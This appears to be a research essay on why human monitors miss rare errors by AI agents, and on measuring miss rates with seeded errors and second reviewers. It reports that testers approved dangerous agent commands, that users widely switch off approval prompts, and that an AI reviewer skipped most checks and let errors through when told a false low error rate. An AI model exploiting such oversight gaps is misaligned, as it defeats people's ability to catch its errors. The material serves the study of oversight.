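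| Prevalence of tools | Miss rate without corrections | Miss rate with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The people with the extra key used it almost entirely to fix misses. Before these corrections, they had missed 27% of the tools at 2% prevalence, about as many as the people without the key. The response times of the people without the key also suggest haste. They answered faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a hit, and they slowed down right after a miss, even though nobody had told them they had missed a tool.

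This is strong evidence that haste caused many of the misses in that task, but some of the effect may remain. Even with corrections, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%. Fleck and Mitroff could not distinguish this rise from chance, but the group had only ten people, with 20 rare tools each to find, so they could easily have overlooked a real increase.

Later experiments showed that the reason people miss rare targets depends on how hard the search is. *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008) compared an easy search, in which the target stands out at once, with a hard one, in which people have to inspect items one by one. In both, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Making people wait before answering removed this effect in the easy search but not in the hard one. People seem to have pressed the wrong key in the easy search and given up too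 soon in the hard one.

People who could correct their answers in a more realistic search of baggage X-rays still frequently missed some types of rare targets (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009). Kosovicheva and colleagues found the same with road hazards. Participants who could change each answer still missed 34% of the hazards at 4% prevalence, compared with 18% at 50%.

In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) later combined these data with ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. When people could correct their answers, low prevalence raised the miss rate by 37 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of the hazards, but by only 6 points for the most dangerous quarter. This fits the idea that a second chance helps people correct slips on obvious targets, but doesn't help with targets they never recognised.

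A monitor who clicks "allow" hundreds of times a day probably makes some of these hasty errors. Whether they can take one back depends on how quickly the agent acts. If developers delayed each command for a few seconds after approval, monitors would have the same chance to correct a mistake as Fleck and Mitroff's participants, but the delay would not help them catch a subtle bug in a long code change.

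### When people widen the category instead

In the cases described so far, rarity makes people more reluctant to report a target, but it can also make them more willing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from clearly purple to clearly blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. Over the session, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The researchers found the same effect, which they called prevalence-induced concept change, when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

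Reviewing an agent's behaviour is more like judging whether a proposal is unethical than like looking for a hammer. Suppose a company asks reviewers to flag answers in which a chatbot sounds overconfident. If the developer fixes the worst cases, the reviewers may start to flag milder ones without noticing that their standard has changed.

The number of flags can then rise even though the agent has improved. Suppose 10% of an agent's 10,000 answers are bad, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 starts with a criterion of 0.5. The reviewer flags 1,134 answers, of which 773 are bad. After the agent is trained further, only 2% of its 10,000 answers are bad, but the reviewer's criterion has drifted down to 0. The reviewer now flags 1,214 answers, of which 179 are bad.

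Participants in many search experiments were told whether their answers were right, but Levari's were not. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference explains the opposite results. People judged 600 dots with feedback after each answer and another 600 without it. In each set, half of the first 200 dots were from the blue half of the range, and then the share dropped to 10% without warning. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they did not. Their d′ stayed about the same in both cases, so the change was mainly in their criterion.

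Lyu and colleagues think that people try to behave consistently, and that they monitor either how often they say yes or which mistakes they make. Suppose someone looks at 1,000 dots and gets 10% of the blue ones and 10% of the purple ones wrong. This is what happens if they change nothing when blue dots become rare:

| Share of blue dots | "Blue" answers | Blue dots missed | Purple dots called blue |
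|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 180 | 10 | 90 |

Without feedback, the person can notice only that they now say "blue" much less often. If they don't realise that blue dots have become rare, they may conclude that they have been too strict and become more willing to say "blue". With feedback, they learn that nine out of ten of their mistakes are false alarms, which is a reason to say "blue" less often.

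In a second experiment, 48 people sorted bumpy and rounded shapes. The results were similar, with one exception. People who first did the set with feedback, in which targets ended up rare, did not then widen the category in the set without feedback. They seem to have carried over their strict criterion, or their belief that targets were rare.

With feedback, people also missed some of the clearest examples when these were rare. A change in how they judged borderline cases wouldn't explain that. They also answered slightly faster, by 31 milliseconds for the dots and 57 for the shapes. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a lower quitting threshold may contribute to the misses even when there is only one item.

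### How feedback changes the effect in realistic tasks

In search tasks, removing feedback usually makes the low-prevalence effect smaller but rarely reverses it. When Kosovicheva and colleagues gave no feedback after each road clip, people missed 27% of the hazards at 4% prevalence and 24% at 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, the miss rates had been 40% and 18%.

Song and Wolfe reanalysed the same answers together with the danger ratings, and with this more sensitive method they did find an effect without feedback. They calculated how dangerous a clip had to look, on a scale from 0 to 1, for people to call it a hazard half the time. When hazards became rare, this threshold rose by 0.13 without feedback and by 0.30 with it. So people became more reluctant to call a clip a hazard in both cases, and their idea of a hazard does not seem to have widened. Song and Wolfe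 suggest that the clips may have been too varied for it to widen, since concept change seems to depend on the range of things people judge.

They also found that people given feedback missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. A developer therefore can't assume that monitors will still catch an agent's worst errors when those errors become rare.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, ran the same letter search with and without feedback, at prevalences of 80% and 20%. With feedback, people missed more targets at the lower prevalence and gave up sooner. Without feedback, the lower prevalence did not reliably change their miss rate or search time, but they raised more false alarms. A meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues also linked feedback to a larger criterion shift. In studies they describe, people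 who compared unfamiliar faces showed the low-prevalence effect only with feedback, and novices and experts who looked for cancerous blood cells became stricter with feedback but did not shift significantly without it.

However, rarity can also raise the miss rate when people get no feedback, as it did in the experiments by Fleck and Mitroff and by Becker and colleagues. The most likely reason is that feedback matters mainly because it shows people how rare targets are, which they can also learn in other ways. Fleck and Mitroff announced before every 200 pictures whether tools would be common or rare. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, each person saw only one prevalence, so no one experienced a drop in prevalence that might have made them doubt their own standard. This explanation is incomplete, because Kosovicheva and colleagues also told people that hazards would be rare,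 and this had little effect without feedback.

If beliefs about rarity matter, a monitor could start requiring more evidence before flagging an error simply because a company announced that its new agent makes far fewer of them. None of these experiments tested this directly, but researchers could easily do so by telling two groups of monitors different error rates for the same agent.

Monitors also usually find out about their false alarms sooner than their misses. They or a colleague will often learn within minutes that an action they stopped was harmless, but they may not learn for weeks, or ever, that an action they allowed was bad. Most of the mistakes they know about are therefore false alarms, which gives them a reason to intervene less. Kosovicheva and colleagues suspect that drivers respond the same way to all the times they braked unnecessarily.

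The closest experiment tested the reverse of this situation, with Kosovicheva and colleagues giving one group feedback only when they missed a hazard. These people missed 26% of the hazards at 4% prevalence and 16% at 50%. Their criterion rose by 0.40, compared with 0.75 with full feedback and 0.13 with none. Hearing only about misses did not prevent the shift, perhaps because people could still work out how rare hazards were. Whenever they answered "no hazard" and no message appeared, they knew they had been right. A monitor of a real agent can't assume that silence means they were right, because an error they missed may not have been discovered yet.

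The bias in an approval record can therefore depend on what feedback monitors get. A monitor who reviews commands and soon hears about every needless stop will probably miss a larger share of bad commands as they become rare, so the number of stops will exaggerate the agent's improvement. A reviewer who judges whether answers are unfair, and never learns whether anyone agreed, may start to flag milder cases as unfair answers become rare, so the number of flags will understate the improvement.

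## Does the effect hold for people watching AI agents?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this effect in people overseeing AI agents. In such a test, many people would oversee the same agent, which would make the same errors for everyone, but in one action out of five for some people and one in 500 for others. Existing studies of agents vary other things, such as how long people have been approving requests, so the evidence about rarity is mostly indirect. These studies show that people who oversee agents can miss a great deal.

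### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest test comes from Anthropic's August 2026 post announcing that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text on the screen had changed.

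Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, a miss rate of 86%. With a sample this large, chance would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. Players of Airport Scanner did better, finding 27% of even the items that almost never appeared. Anthropic's classifier, a program that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers rejected.

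The study can't show that rarity caused the misses, because every tester saw exactly one dangerous command. To measure the effect of rarity, Anthropic would have needed a second group that saw such commands often. If that group had also approved 86% of them, rarity would not explain the misses.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. If they rejected 3%, as ordinary users do, their d′ was about 0.8, so they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected only 0.1%, their d′ was about 2, and they missed so many dangerous commands mainly because their criterion for rejecting a command was very strict.

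The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop could be partly fatigue and partly a low-prevalence effect, because people who see 50 harmless prompts in a row also learn that dangerous ones are rare. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at about 1 in 7 after five harmless prompts, and at 1 in 52 after fifty.

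It could also reflect who the testers were. Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who click through quickly. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in that group, so the 5% may be imprecise.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have been more careless than real users. But people are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and the comparison used commands of the kind that its classifier is meant to block. I would not rely on 13.6% as an estimate of the share of dangerous commands that real users catch. But even if they caught three times that share, they would still miss 59%.

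Anthropic had a model grade the harm in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. People evidently do let serious errors through in real work. But the figures don't give a miss rate, because they leave out harmful actions that users stopped and all unflagged sessions. Users also chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have involved different tasks.

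There are at least four possible reasons why someone approves a dangerous command:

- **Rarity:** they don't expect one, because almost all commands are harmless.
- **Fatigue:** they have answered so many prompts that they no longer read them.
- **Trust:** they believe that this agent wouldn't do anything dangerous.
- **Difficulty:** they read the command but don't see what is wrong with it.

Of these causes, rarity and trust should both raise the miss rate as an agent improves and its errors become less common. Fatigue depends on how many requests the monitor handles, so it could decrease if a better agent asks for permission less often. The effect of difficulty depends on which errors remain after training.

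### Fatigue

Researchers have studied fatigue in monitoring since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. People get worse at spotting infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, several studies have found that people can't sustain efficient attention for hours. The vigilance decrement differs from the low-prevalence effect because it can occur even when signals stay equally rare throughout a session.

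People who approve an agent's actions also have to respond to every request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named it a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends 500 actions a day to a human reviewer can be less safe than one that sends five, because the routine requests use up attention needed to catch the dangerous one.

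These accounts are plausible, but they don't measure how much fatigue adds to the miss rate. The most relevant number is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, but it has other possible explanations.

There is better evidence that many people stop reviewing altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without their approval. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

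*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Those 80 users weren't checking the agent's actions, so their cases don't show people missing errors while watching. Even when users approve actions themselves, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

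In Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, experienced users let more sessions run without manual approval than new users did, but they also interrupted the agent more often. This gives some reason to doubt that people simply stop paying attention, because if experience only made them more careless, we would expect both kinds of oversight to decline.

However, the extra interruptions may have other explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings also push new users towards approving each action, so they have less need to interrupt. And experienced users kept using the product when others stopped, so they may have been different from the start.

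More interruptions don't necessarily mean a higher catch rate, either. Suppose new users get 6 bad turns in every 100 and interrupt 5 of them. Experienced users give the agent harder work, so they get 20 bad turns in every 100, and they interrupt 9 of them. Their interruption rate is almost twice as high, but their catch rate is only 45%, compared with 83% for new users.

### Trust in a reliable machine

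Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a reliable machine too little because they assume it is working. The idea comes largely from aviation, where automation left pilots to watch for its failures.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 people on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer watched four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The computer corrected most of them, and the participants had to catch the rest. For some participants, the computer always caught the same number of faults, either 14 or 9 of the 16. For the others, it alternated between the two every ten minutes.

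The people with the alternating computer soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the constant computer caught far fewer, although both groups had done similarly well when they monitored the gauges by hand. When the computer stopped working entirely for the last 20 minutes, those used to the constant computer improved but did not catch up. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports two experiments of this kind with 40 people, in which detection was also much worse when reliability was constant.

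Parasuraman and colleagues think this result occurs because people who see a machine behave consistently form a fixed view of it early on and stop questioning it. Rarity doesn't explain the result, because the alternating computer left an average of 4.5 faults per ten minutes, between the 2 and 7 that the constant computers left. Fatigue doesn't explain it well either, because both groups worked for the same length of time.

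Surprisingly, whether the computer with constant reliability left 2 faults or 7 for people to catch made no significant difference. This is evidence against a strong effect of rarity, but the experiment had so few people that it could easily have missed a moderate one. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people did catch more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

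Comparisons between more and less reliable machines usually can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of how rare errors are, because a less reliable machine both fails more often and gives people less reason to trust it. They may be better at ruling out inattention. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so reliability probably affects misses in some other way.

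Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment that isolates the effect of trust more cleanly. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. Some were told that another teacher had given the grade, and others that an AI system had. Teachers were less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. When the grade was too lenient, the supposed source made no difference. Both groups saw the same work with the same error, so neither rarity nor difficulty can explain the gap.

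The result also shows that people's trust in AI can depend on the kind of error. One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, suggests that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. If monitors do the same, they might question an agent that skips a safety check but accept one that refuses a reasonable request.

Users of Claude Code reject a far larger share of its plans than of its commands, so they are willing to object, and trust in the agent as a whole can't be the only reason they approve so many commands. But a rejected plan isn't necessarily a caught error, since the user may prefer another approach. Plans also come up less often than commands, are easier to read and probably need changes more often, so fatigue, difficulty or the rarity of errors could explain the difference equally well.

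Trust may also return quickly after an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a coding agent produced some solutions with a hidden defect and others that visibly failed a test. When a hidden defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct solution came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so this is only weak evidence that a single success can make people relax.

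### A better robot that got closer attention

An experiment with a robot arm found the opposite of complacency. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise the arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole. The robot was set to fail in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Participants believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded.

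Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the better robot and so to miss more of its failures. They also expected more unnecessary corrections of the worse robot. Both predictions were wrong:

| | Robot fails in 75% of attempts | Robot fails in 25% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Failures not corrected | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 3.3 | 3.2 |
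| Criterion c | 0.42 | −0.31 |

I calculated the last two rows from the average error rates, so they are approximate. They suggest that people could tell good attempts from bad ones equally well in both groups and only their criterion differed. To make as few mistakes as possible, participants would have needed a criterion of about −0.34 with the worse robot and 0.34 with the better one, but their actual criteria were almost exactly the reverse.

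Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the better robot and stepped in as soon as it seemed to go wrong, but gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt. The timing fits this explanation, since people corrected the better robot about a second earlier in two of the three styles of movement tested. The pattern also resembles the way people widen their categories when they get no feedback on their judgements.

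Another possibility is that supervising the worse robot was tiring. It was going to fail 48 times, compared with 16 for the better one, and each correction meant pushing the arm by hand. But people missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, which is the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue.

This is good evidence that people don't automatically watch a better machine less closely. But it is weak evidence about rare errors, because even the better robot failed in one attempt out of four, which kept reminding participants that they were needed. Someone who oversees an agent that errs once in 1,000 actions may go days without a reminder. Participants also watched one movement at a time, could see clearly where each shape was going, and had a financial reason to pay attention.

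The study also gives inconsistent evidence on whether silence can be treated as approval. Wang and colleagues report that 7.1% of uncorrected attempts were failures with the better robot and 4.1% with the worse one, and they advise designers to put less weight on silence when a robot is highly competent. But their miss rates imply roughly 1% for the better robot and 26% for the worse one. Averaging over participants is unlikely to produce such a large discrepancy, so I wouldn't rely on this advice.

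### Errors that are hard to see

People also miss many errors when errors are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, four of each participant's six programming tasks contained a defect, and two of those defects were hidden. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Rarity can't be the main reason for these misses, and six tasks are too few to cause much fatigue. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but in 23 of these they did only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent whether its code was right. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

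One task involved a program that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Participants could run it many times without noticing the error. To expose it, they had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in this task but only 8% in the hardest one. Differences between errors can therefore matter as much as how common errors are, which is what psychologists usually test.

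Other studies of agents found similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a step-by-step record of a computer-using agent's actions missed small errors with a large impact. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt did not give users enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The difficulty of judging an action is a less convincing explanation for the misses in Anthropic's experiment, since the company describes the commands as clearly dangerous.

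A monitor's miss rate can rise during training even if the monitor doesn't change, because the errors that remain can be harder to spot. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. A monitor who catches 90% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones catches 78 in total. Training then removes 75 of the obvious errors but only 5 of the subtle ones. The same monitor catches 9 of the 20 remaining errors, so the miss rate rises from 22% to 55%. A developer who saw only the totals might mistake this rise for a low-prevalence effect.

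### The incentive to check less

The most direct recent evidence on rarity in AI work comes from people who label data. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which miss rates fell and false alarm rates rose as targets became more common. In one experiment, people missed more than half of the targets when 10% of cases were targets. Labelling is similar to explicit approval because the person judges one case at a time. But labellers don't watch an agent work, and they have less reason to form a view of how trustworthy it is.

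People who oversee agents also decide how much effort to spend on each case, and rare errors make this effort less worthwhile. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises older models of how people supervise machines, which assume that people choose what information to look at by weighing its expected value against the effort of getting it. Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, works out in *Counting the Bandages* what this assumption implies for someone who checks AI-written drafts.

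Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. Someone who checks it for V minutes has a probability of e^(−V/κ) of missing an error that is there, where κ is the average time it takes to find one. An error costs R minutes to repair if the checker finds it, and c minutes if it gets through. One more minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the time it is expected to save is more than a minute. The checker should therefore stop when

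miss rate = e^(−V/κ) = q†/q, where q† = κ/(c − R)

If errors are rarer than q†, checking isn't worthwhile at all. In Lijo's example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with one that got through, so q† is about 0.85%. These are the best choices at different error rates:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Miss rate | Errors caught per 1,000 drafts | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
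|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 92 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 42 | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 12 | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 100% | 0 | 5 |

As the AI improves, the number of errors that get through stays the same until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked. Lijo writes that a better model makes the work "faster, not cleaner". When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, errors become ten times rarer but recorded corrections become about 60 times rarer, even though the checker is alert, knows the true error rate and takes all of the harm into account.

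Real monitors may have a stronger incentive to stop checking, because someone else often has to deal with the errors they miss. If a monitor bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes, q† rises from 0.85% to 10%, and none of the checking in the table is worth that monitor's effort.

The exact numbers depend on assumptions, such as that each draft has at most one important error and that the chance of finding it follows an exponential curve. But Lijo shows that, for any detection curve, people who overestimate an AI's reliability spend the same time or less on checking and let through at least as many errors. In the example, someone who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted, provided that the true error rate is above 8.5%.

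Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It reviewed short financial briefs, each containing nine figures, and could look up the correct figures one at a time. Lijo had planted an error in some of the briefs. According to the instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contained an error.

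The reviewer largely followed this arithmetic. When Lijo told it truthfully that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. It rarely did only some of the checks, although the model predicts a gradual change and a few lookups would have caught some of the errors.

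Lijo then gave the reviewer drafts with an error rate of 30% but told it that the rate was 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified but checked nothing.

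A false belief about the error rate was therefore enough to make the reviewer miss errors, even though errors were common. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it missed errors only because it had not looked up those lines.

Lijo says the test isn't direct evidence about people. The AI reviewer's instructions gave it exact costs, so it was partly just following instructions when it did the sums. The test also can't show whether a reviewer gets worse at recognising rare errors, because no drafts in the 2% condition contained an error and only one draft in the 5% condition did.

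Still, some people describe making a similar calculation. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, one user said they examined an AI's work at first but stopped once they knew it was "doing a good job". Another checked high-priority work more carefully than low-priority work. In the experiment that followed, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that checking for longer would have led them to fix more defects.

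## Measuring how many errors a monitor misses

An approval record can't show a monitor's miss rate, because a monitor who catches most of a few errors can make as many stops as one who misses most of a large number. A longer record has the same ambiguity.

A developer therefore needs another source of information about the bad actions. They can plant a known number of errors, ask a second person to review the same actions independently, or later examine a random sample of the approved actions.

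### Planting known errors

Many airports test their screeners with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1–4% of bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, a message immediately shows whether the software added it. If it did, the screener checks the bag again without the fake item. If not, staff inspect the bag further. Supervisors at US airports have to check each screener's results every month and order extra training if the results fall below a target, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

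In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Telling good screeners from poor ones took many planted threats. After about 100 per screener, real differences between people accounted for roughly 70% of the variation in their catch rates, and chance for the rest. Raising this share to 90% took at least 357 per screener, slightly more than the average screener was shown in half a year.

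The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners whose catch rate for planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding these items. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted ones. Buser and colleagues therefore warn that a screener who catches 90% of planted threats may not catch 90% of real ones. Planted errors seem more useful for comparing people or periods than for measuring the true miss rate.

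A developer could plant errors among an agent's actions, known as seeded errors, as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a bad action, and collect real errors from the agent's past work that meet this standard.
2. Adapt each one to the task at hand. Mix the results with untouched errors and ask someone who knows the agent to pick out the seeds. If they do better than chance, the monitor might too.
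3. Insert the seeds at random points, and make sure that approving one does no harm. In Anthropic's swapped-prompt study, for instance, only the text on the screen changed.
4. Insert some odd-looking but harmless actions as well, to measure the false alarm rate.
5. Record every response, and retire seeds that the monitor has already seen.

Airports often lack a false alarm rate for their screeners. Buser and colleagues could not calculate one from ordinary rejections, because screeners also reject bags for reasons such as oversized liquids. Counting how often a monitor stops an AI agent has the same problem, because many stops have nothing to do with errors.

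Seeding is easiest when the agent asks for permission and waits. If the monitor watches the agent work, everything that follows the seed has to look as if the bad action happened. A developer could show a recording instead, but monitors who know it is a recording may behave differently.

### How many seeds it takes

To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

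n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

seeds. For a catch rate of 70% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323. At one seed per 100 actions, the monitor has to review 32,300 actions. Someone who reviews 200 a day would need about 160 working days, and the developer may well have replaced the agent by then.

A margin of error of 10 percentage points requires only 81 seeds. Ten monitors could also review 323 seeds between them in about 16 days, but this would measure their average catch rate, with only about 32 seeds for each person. The seeds are also divided among kinds of error. If 300 of the 323 are formatting mistakes and 23 are deletions of data, the test shows very little about how often monitors miss deletions.

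### How seeds change what they measure

Seeds also make errors more common, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are bad. One seed per 100 actions adds 100 more, so the monitor reviews 110 bad actions instead of 10.

The effect on the catch rate could be large. Suppose a monitor with a d′ of 2.5 catches 70% of the seeds during the test. If the monitor adjusted to prevalence like an ideal observer, their criterion would rise by 0.96 once the seeds stopped, and they would catch only 33% of the agent's real errors. People usually adjust less, but even if the criterion rose by half as much, the catch rate would fall to 52%. In either case, the monitor would miss far more errors in ordinary work than the 30% they missed in the test.

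Using fewer seeds reduces this problem but makes the test much longer:

| Seeds | Bad actions the monitor sees | Increase in prevalence | Actions needed for 323 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 11 times | 32,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 times | 323,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 1.1 times | 3.23 million |

One solution is to seed permanently, as airports do. The higher prevalence is then part of the monitor's normal work, so the test measures the miss rate under the conditions the developer cares about. The result still doesn't apply to monitors who work without seeds, or to approvals from before the seeding began. Another option is to give many people one seed each, so nobody gets used to seeing seeds, but this takes hundreds of monitors.

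A short test with many errors can at least show which monitors are likely to do worse when errors are rare. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students search for a letter T among similar shapes, with a T in either 50% or 10% of the displays. Students who scored well at one prevalence tended to score well at the other, with a correlation of 0.67. But the average score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, fell from 56% at the higher prevalence to 40% at the lower one. With a drop like this, a developer who tested monitors only with frequent errors would overestimate how well they do when errors are rarer.

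Immediate feedback on seeds can also distort the result, since it tends to strengthen the low-prevalence effect. The message after a stop can mislead monitors too. Buser and colleagues mention that screeners who only ever meet planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that nothing was planted. Similarly, a monitor who stops a real error and then reads "this was not a test" might assume there was no error.

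### Seeds that are too easy

Seeds may also be easier to spot than real errors. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the planted item lay at an unnatural angle to the things around it, such as a bomb that didn't line up with the laptop and belt. This made the item easier to find, but the overall effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without such flaws, the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%.

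That is reassuring for airports, but it may not apply to agents. An X-ray of a bomb shows what a bomb looks like, but an invented error in a program may lack whatever makes real errors hard to notice. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed planting defects in software, and critics later argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997).

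Real errors from the agent's past are better seeds, but a collection of them will contain too few of the kind that everyone overlooks, because somebody had to notice each one first. The best seeds are probably errors that a monitor approved and that were discovered only later, through a complaint or a failure.

### A second, independent reviewer

A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate the miss rate from the agent's real errors. Suppose two reviewers check the same actions without seeing each other's decisions. The first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 of the errors are found by both. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second finds about half of all errors. If the second reviewer's 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20 errors. Together the reviewers found 16 different errors, so both missed 4. The first reviewer missed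 8 of the 20, a miss rate of 40%.

This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later see how many of the animals in a second catch have marks. If the two people find n₁ and n₂ errors, and m of these are the same, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

With few errors, a version by Chapman is less biased:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 13 × 11 / 7 − 1 = 19.4

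El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six such formulas in simulated code inspections and recommended Chapman's for two people. But any formula gives an imprecise estimate when there is little data. The standard error in this example is about 3, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from 16, the number already found, to about 25.

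Somebody also has to confirm that each flagged action was really bad and decide which errors both reviewers found. If the reviewers describe one of the six shared errors so differently that it looks like two errors, the first formula gives 24 instead of 20. That formula requires the number of shared errors as well as each reviewer's total. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops alternative methods for cases where nobody recorded which defects both inspectors detected.

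### Shared blind spots

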